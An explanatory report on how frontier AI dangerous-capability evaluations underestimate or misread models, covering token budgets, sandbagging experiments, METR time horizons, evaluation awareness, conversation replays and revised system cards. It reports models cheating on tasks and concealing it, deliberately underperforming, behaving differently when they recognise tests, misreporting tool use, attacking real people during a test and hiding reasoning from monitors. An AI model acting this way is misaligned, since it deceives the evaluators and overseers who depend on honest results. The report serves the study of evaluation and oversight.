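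McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's results on 71 short hacking challenges. All ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show the limit of their ability. In mathematics, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is. This weakens a common argument for release, that a model is no more dangerous than those already on sale.

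A tight token budget affects results on longer tasks most, because the tokens a model needs grow with the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. In AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

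AISI measured time horizons for its hacking tasks as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than usual. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer that forecasts from low-budget tests will therefore tend to expect a dangerous ability, and start work on its safeguards, too late.

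Some tests have found little or no gain. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens and found that one model gained almost nothing on the hacking benchmark Cybench. However, that test only doubled the limit, a much narrower range than AISI's. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports real but uneven gains on Cybench and no meaningful gain on a benchmark of defensive security work.

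AISI thinks a larger computing budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. In its hacking tests, the model received automatic confirmation when it succeeded. This is fairly realistic, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. Such feedback is less realistic for expert questions, where the average gain fell from 15.5 points with it to 8.3 without it. If AISI is right, extra computing should help less in biology, where a model may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result.

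### METR's evaluation of o1

OpenAI's o1 shows how a weak set-up and an early checkpoint can lower a model's scores. METR tested o1 before its launch in December 2024 and significantly improved its performance by adapting a scaffold to it. With this scaffold, o1 did about as well as people given two hours per task. In a blog post from that month, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the result before the changes at about one hour, which would mean that METR's early adjustments doubled it.

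METR did not consider the improved result a good upper bound on o1's abilities. It judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, caused by problems such as misused tools rather than by the model's limits. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used to train the model. METR also saw o1 solve a reasoning problem that no public model had solved in its tests, which suggested more ability than the overall score did.

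METR counted failures as spurious even when it did not expect a quick repair, so Mowshowitz was probably too optimistic in expecting that the tool problems would be easy to fix and that o1 might soon reach four hours. One METR researcher estimated that a little work would fix about half of the spurious failures in earlier models. Even that could raise a score substantially. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and 42 of its 60 failures are spurious, repairing half of those would raise its score to 61, provided the model then succeeds on them.

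US AISI and UK AISI had similar trouble with tools in their own test of o1. Their published error bars reflected only how much scores varied from task to task. The institutes acknowledged that the bars did not cover how much the results might change with a different scaffold. On Cybench, the US institute also stopped each attempt after 100 messages. o1 solved 35% of the challenges in an average single attempt, and 45% when given ten attempts at each.

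METR and the two institutions also tested early versions of the model rather than the one customers got, and OpenAI ran at least some of its own danger tests on an earlier checkpoint. According to Mowshowitz, the results published as o1's were often worse than those of o1-preview, the model it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon explained that the checkpoint was worse at following instructions and that the released model was better. Roon blamed the pace of progress, which meant the company had to write up its tests more often. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

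OpenAI rated o1's risk as low for hacking and autonomy, and medium for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The assessment was incomplete, because some of the danger results OpenAI had at launch came from a weaker version of the model. This does not show that the ratings were wrong, and the final o1 was probably much closer to the tested checkpoint than the finished GPT-4 was to the version in METR's study, which had not been trained for use. OpenAI later said in its defence that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models, but according to one of its own employees, this was not true of o1.

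### What happens when researchers hide an ability on purpose?

Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so nobody can say how much of it a test has missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability they have already measured and seeing how much of it testers recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of it. For multiple-choice questions, this took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also tended to restore ability on other kinds.

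When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on answers that were often wrong, the models still performed below their true ability, however many examples were used. Trial-and-reward training could recover much of the lost performance, but only if the models' starting answers were good enough and the testers could recognise a correct answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of experiment into a contest. One team at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which hid abilities in some tests. A second team had to identify which models did this. It first spent up to 160 working hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal workings. It judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the models that hid an ability and wrongly flagged all three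 that did not.

The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding capabilities. Training on examples from other tests did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes also improved honest models.

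Those false accusations matter less in a capability assessment than they did in the contest. A developer needs to know whether a model can cross a threshold, regardless of why it failed earlier. If one example raises an honest model's score, the earlier test underestimated that model too.

So a model's failure after prompting alone is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, even if capable people have put weeks of work into the prompting. Failure after fine-tuning on correct examples from the same test is considerably stronger evidence. This conclusion has limits, because both groups of researchers worked with models well below the frontier and used tests with clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues also caution that an ability hidden by training may be easier to recover than one that a model conceals for its own reasons.

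Another weakness of fine-tuning is that someone has to supply correct examples. Greenblatt and colleagues expect it to be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers new threats, and testers have no correct example of a threat that nobody has devised yet. Fine-tuning also does not show what a model could do with better tools or a better scaffold, so testers have to examine those separately.

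## What happens when models outgrow or game the tests?

Better elicitation cannot raise a score above the test's maximum. Once a model solves almost every task, testers cannot tell whether the next model is slightly better or far better. Testers also learn less when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or when it cheats and its score no longer reflects the skill they meant to measure.

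### From 35% to 100% on Cybench

Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges. In late 2024, o1 averaged 35% on it in single attempts. By April 2026, Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners, largely because of the model's hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran 35 of the challenges ten times each, and the model succeeded every time. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about frontier models. OpenAI's Astra later scored perfectly on ExploitBench, another hacking test.

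A model that can barely solve competition puzzles and one that finds unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help would both score 100% on Cybench. Anthropic had to try Mythos Preview on real software to learn that it could find such flaws. A developer can still conclude from a perfect score that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, but it cannot tell from the score how much the latest model improved, which it needs to know to forecast the next improvement.

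Anthropic tried to estimate the jump by combining hundreds of benchmarks into one index. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so that models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. But most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its position on the scale was very uncertain. Anthropic found that its models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as in the earlier one, depending on where it divided the periods.

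That range mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress. The company concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it. It had interviewed the people behind the gains and traced the gains to human research, and in daily use the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It acknowledged that the basis was hard to show to others, because the model did very well on any task clear enough to serve as a formal test. Staff impressions are much harder for outsiders to check than benchmark scores.

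### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but there is still a limit to what it can measure. METR hires skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Human reviewers check runs that look like cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

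METR next fits a logistic curve, which describes how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is exactly one half. Suppose that h is two hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance at a half-hour task, 50% at a two-hour task and 20% at an eight-hour task.

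The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the model's running time, since models usually finish much faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some tasks near its horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

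To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Two imaginary models with horizons of 16 and 55 hours, again with b equal to 1, would succeed on 67% and 87% of eight-hour tasks. If the suite had ten such tasks, the stronger model would solve about two more than the weaker one, a difference that could easily be luck.

METR ran into this problem with an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The interval covers chance variation but not every choice in the method. In March, a METR researcher tried other reasonable ways of fitting the data, and most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models and often raised their 80% horizons (METR,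 2026).

Testers can raise a test's ceiling by writing harder tasks, but this takes time. METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, six months after the warning. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons more than triple in six months.

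Some of the new tasks cannot be marked automatically. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but they need expert markers, so they are slower and more subjective than the tests they supplement. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

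### Eleven hours or 270?

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different time horizons from the same set of runs, depending on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any public model it had tested in the same standard scaffold.

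| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | The model did not do the work, and the figure is far beyond the suite's reliable range |

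METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the doubtful runs can bias the result. If a model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot solve honestly, discarding those runs removes many likely failures and makes the model look more capable than it is.

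More runs of the same kind would not settle the matter, because METR would still not know how Sol would have done without cheating. METR also thinks the scaffold and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two careful testers could therefore get different horizons for the same model. Cheating can also take technical skill, so a run that METR marks as a failure may still contain evidence of an ability that matters for security.

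Other testers have the same difficulty. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one hacking test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert in AISI's systems, though it did no damage.

Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. METR took some reassurance from this, because it thought the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

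The online author peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task containing a tempting shortcut, with and without a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that the line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, a low rate of cheating in a recognisable test would be weak evidence of how often a model cheats elsewhere.

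### How often do models recognise a test?

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and the rates they report vary widely because they count different things. The highest recent figure for a model's unprompted thinking is 96%. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in that share of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技's article on AISI's report of 2 December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

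A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it by examining their internal workings during automated audits. It counted cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The results would be too reassuring if the model became more cautious in 43% of audits, and too alarming if it took more risks because it thought nothing was real.

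*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that in about 29% of transcripts, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The three percentages do not form a trend, since each uses a different definition or set of tests. Anthropic's own series, which rises from 32% to 43%, is better evidence of an increase.

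Models identify tests at higher rates still when asked directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name often gave the tests away. These results show what a model can detect when asked, which is more than it usually thinks about unprompted.

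Testers often look for awareness in a model's written reasoning, and that evidence may be getting weaker. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI's technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than expected.

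### Why awareness matters more for conduct than for ability

If a model behaves well in a test it has recognised, testers do not know how it would behave when it thinks the situation is real. But a model cannot solve a hard problem just by recognising that it is a test, so a high score achieved without cheating still shows ability. Test awareness can distort a measurement of ability only when the model deliberately does badly, which makes the score too low.

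Testers can also partly counter deliberate underperformance. In the experiments with password-locked and sandbagging models, fine-tuning on a few correct answers often restored the hidden ability. This does not work for tests of how a model tends to behave, because the training would change the tendency that testers want to observe.

Bad behaviour in a test remains informative even if the model suspects a simulation. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper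 recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, whether or not the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising that they were being tested.

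Conduct and ability are not fully separate. METR could not measure Sol's ability because of its conduct, and some thresholds now depend on both. For instance, the risk behind Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

### Replaying real conversations before release

One way to avoid a recognisable test is to build it from real conversations. In July 2026 Williams and colleagues described how OpenAI does this with past ChatGPT conversations. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds. The researchers use the resulting rates as forecasts and check them after release by applying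 the same graders to real traffic.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, spanning August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real results, but they used a method they had improved after the model's release. For the three earlier models they worked entirely in hindsight.

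When the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. The replays' forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five.

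However, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall for GPT-5.4. The replays were more accurate than this simpler forecast on only 11 of the 20 kinds. They did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed noticeably, beating it on 8. A developer most needs a warning in those cases but does not know beforehand which they will be.

The worst forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.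 The audit did better at discovering the behavior. A replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model in which it appeared.

Replaying conversations also largely removed the signs of a test. On three measures of evaluation awareness, results for the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. By contrast, reasoning about the oversight process was more than 500 times as common in OpenAI's alignment tests as in real use.

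Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent opens files, runs programs and uses online services that may have changed since. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate these tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, an AI judge asked to pick the real session chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only services. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's data. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data.

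Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Even if the sample contained no failures, the true rate could be as high as about three per million, at 95% confidence. On a service with a billion conversations, that would mean about 3,000 failures.

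Old conversations are also a poor guide to new abilities. People do not ask a weak model to carry out a two-week project, so a sample of its traffic will contain few such requests, and replaying it will not show how a stronger model handles them. The main study also left out business customers, software developers' direct access and OpenAI's coding product, where some of the most demanding work happens. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in models' abilities, and they recommend separate testing for extreme risks. A model able to help design a new weapon could answer a million everyday questions without revealing that ability, because nobody in the sample had asked for such help.

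## What do late, missing and revised system cards show?

A developer may publish a system card after people can already use the model, or never publish one. It may also revise a published card, either to fix typos and labels or to change what it claims about the model's abilities or safeguards. These cases show different things about the assessment, though critics tend to treat them all as signs of a bad one. A late card does not prove that the testing was late. Without a card, outsiders cannot tell how thorough the assessment was. Only a changed claim can show directly that a developer got something wrong, and often it doesn't.

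### Three weeks without a card for deep research

OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025. It ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. At first only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, the day it began offering the tool to $20-a-month subscribers (Willison, 2025). That was 23 days after launch, or 22 if the tool launched on 3 February, as FutureSearch (2025) reports.

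The blog post *We're in Deep Research* called OpenAI's release of Deep Research without a system card strongly against the spirit of AI companies' White House and Seoul pledges to report on significant new models. It quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who regretted that there was not even a brief discussion of red teaming. A petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, asked OpenAI to publish the card without waiting until it widened access.

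OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated a model Medium for hacking, a first for the company. OpenAI had rated o3-mini, released two days before deep research, Low. The card also warned that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would make them High, and that the company expected them to get there soon. OpenAI urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials, but it published this advice three weeks after Pro subscribers received the tool. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach High.

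It is less clear whether the assessment was also late. OpenAI says it ran its safety tests, dangerous-capability tests and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then took extra time before the wider release for more human probing and automated testing of "select risks". If that is right, the ratings were ready on time and only their publication was late. But paying customers were already using the tool during the extra testing, so the assessment of those risks, which OpenAI did not name, was incomplete at launch. An earlier card would not have required OpenAI to withhold the tool, because its framework at the time allowed it to release models rated Medium.

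Outsiders also had to wait for the system card to learn of a new weakness in the tests, which was that deep research could look up the answers, and to examine how OpenAI handled it. In hacking challenges, the model sometimes found published solutions and sometimes came across partial hints without looking for them. OpenAI also calculated a generous estimate that included these attempts, and the model still fell short of the High risk threshold. This was a sensible check, because looking up answers can only raise a score.

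### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Three more releases in 2025 drew the same complaint. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, on 16 April. Google said it regarded the March version as an experimental release, had already done safety testing, and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

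OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A month later it published some safety results for the model, covering topics such as harmful content and false statements but not dangerous capabilities.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July and issued its card on 20 August. The nearest thing to an explanation in the meantime came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, who said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results.

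| Model | Public access | Card | Gap | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | 23 days | Further tests before wider release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 days | Experimental release |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | 42 days | Tests done, results unpublished |

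Such delays did not begin in 2025. OpenAI published the card for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, 87 days after launch.

Google's explanation is weak on misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon can get it from an experimental model as easily as from a finished one. OpenAI's reason for skipping a system card for GPT-4.1 is better in principle. If a model is clearly weaker than one the company has already assessed, a full new assessment will probably find little. But outsiders need some evidence that the model is weaker, and that evidence would normally appear in the card.

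### A deleted sentence about GPT-4.5

In the original system card for GPT-4.5, dated 27 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model was "not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI deleted the line within hours, for unclear reasons. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also reported that the line was missing from the updated card linked in the launch post.

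The original card contained decent evidence for the deleted sentence. GPT-4.5 did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the dangerous-capability tests. Given 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. METR put its time horizon at around 30 minutes. OpenAI rated its risk Medium for weapons and persuasion, and Low for hacking and autonomy. OpenAI's current summary page, *GPT-4.5 system card*, has the same four ratings, so the deletion changed how the company described the model but not how it assessed the risks.

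Still, the episode is a fair argument against silent editing. How much the public learns about a model can depend on whether it is labeled "frontier". Less than seven weeks after withdrawing that label from GPT-4.5, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would have no system card because it was not a frontier model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the company withdrew the label from GPT-4.5.

The web version of the deep research card still bears the date 25 February 2025, but it now includes a table of High and Critical thresholds that closely matches the framework OpenAI adopted that April. The surrounding text uses the older ratings, which ran from Low to Critical and covered persuasion. Someone probably inserted the table later, perhaps by accident when moving the card to a new site. The page has no change log, so a reader could easily mistake the newer thresholds for the ones OpenAI applied in February.

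### What Anthropic's change logs contain

Anthropic puts a dated list of changes at the front of its system cards. The table covers five of these cards and a separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

| Document | Logged entries | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 card, November 2025 | 9 | Corrected an account of training data for a puzzle benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.6 card, February 2026 | 8 | Lowered four scores slightly and reworded a commitment |
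| Claude Mythos Preview card, April 2026 | 4, all on 8 April | Removed a quotation that came from another model and updated an outside evaluator's findings |
| Claude Mythos Preview risk report, April 2026 | 4 | Narrowed a claim about testing of the monitoring system |
| Claude Opus 4.8 card, May 2026 | 1 | Corrected the token budget for one test from 1 million to unlimited |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, June 2026 | 10 | Described a new version of a safeguard and corrected a risk rating in the summary |

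Of the 32 entries for the five system cards, 17 concern typos, names, labels, layout, links or credits. The rest include some real mistakes, the clearest of which is in the Opus 4.5 card and concerns ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic had pooled the benchmark's public training and test puzzles, reshuffled them and trained the model on part of the mixture, but had stated that it trained only on the public training puzzles. The original graph also showed scores on the public test puzzles, some of which may therefore have been in the training data. On 24 November, the day of the launch, Anthropic replaced the graph with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training.

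That card launched with an error that affects how far anyone should trust a score. But ARC-AGI-1 measures general reasoning, and Anthropic did not use it to judge whether the model had crossed a danger threshold.

After releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, using a better method for detecting cheating. It found three more improper solutions by a single agent and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several agents working together, Anthropic flagged 11 answers, blocked the leaked solutions and ran those problems again. Eight were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Both launch scores were therefore about a quarter of a point too high. A developer that stopped checking at launch would have left the higher scores in place and had no correction to report.

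Small edits can also matter. Three days after publishing its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed a passage about red teaming. According to the log in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the red teamers had tested one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a reader of the first version could reasonably have thought that the safeguard had passed a broader test, and monitoring was part of the case that the risk was low. The same day, Anthropic clarified that some of its conclusions covered only failures like those it had seen in Mythos Preview, not every future alignment risk.

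### When a reworded promise was the original promise

The first version of the Opus 4.6 system card described a promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities. The card's log shows that Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models" on 10 February 2026, explaining that it wanted to match the promise's original wording. This suggests that Anthropic was correcting the card rather than weakening the commitment.

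The promise mattered because it replaced a difficult decision about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic then had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It could easily rule this out for models with benchmark scores below a certain level, but Opus 4.5 had roughly reached that level, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 staff who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could do the job. To avoid more close calls, Anthropic promised to write a full sabotage report for each later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, as if the model had crossed the threshold.

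So the word "frontier" had been there from the start. The corrected sentence leaves out "clearly", which makes it slightly broader than the original. The promise covered Opus 4.6 on any reading, and Anthropic published the model's sabotage report on 10 February, at least four days after the system card. The delay is a better reason for criticism than the edit, because customers had the model before they could read the argument that it was safe.

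### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

The largest revision in any of these logs followed a policy change. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters for several kinds of request. If a user asked for dangerous help with hacking or biology, a weaker model answered and the user was told. For requests about building frontier AI models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer with no notice to the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

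Researchers found the passage in the 319-page card and objected within hours. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though they could be frustrating, but objected to the hidden one. A Hacker News user, frb, reproduced the company's reasoning in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. The company reasoned that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, and that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it sooner. Anthropic apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and switched to visible handling by Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusal altogether.

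On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the card to match. The original description had been accurate, and critics knew about the limits only because Anthropic had disclosed them. The revision is not evidence that the company misjudged what the model could do.

The hidden limits could have misled outside testers, though. A tester who used the public version to measure skill at AI research might have recorded a weakened answer as the best the model could do. The developer would then have partly caused the elicitation gap (the difference between the skill measured and the model's actual skill), and the tester's only warning would have been one passage in a very long document.

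On 24 April 2026, OpenAI also updated its GPT-5.5 card to keep up with the product, describing the safeguards for software developers' direct access to the model. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded another change that August, but OpenAI had only replaced a suggested link at the foot of the page.

A revised card may therefore have been right when the developer published it, and an unrevised one may be wrong. A later event, rather than an edit, raised doubts about the GPT-5.6 card's statement on cyberattacks.

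### The shifting benchmark figures for Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in a blog post on 3 September 2026, and several test results in the post changed that afternoon and again the next day. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The changed figures were in the launch post, not in the system card.

| Result in the post | First version | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
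|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (false statements) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, hardest tier of FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest tier of FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes so the figures gave its best estimate of the models available to users. OpenAI had also taken the post down for a time. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and later said that it could not disclose the reason but that the benchmark figures had nothing to do with it.

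Some of the edits made Astra look better, and Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, pointed out that rerunning tests until the numbers improve is good marketing. But other edits did not favor Astra. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical benchmark, and Astra's hallucination rate, which had been halved, went back up. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, since test settings often change in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies that revise a score to state what they changed about the test. OpenAI's post had footnotes but no such record, so readers had to reconstruct the changes from web archives. The system card gave little detail about the hallucination test, and Reuel and Hardy noted that it omitted even the number of questions.

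The choice of scaffold affected scores far more than any of the edits did. On the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post. The benchmark's creators measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with their standard one.

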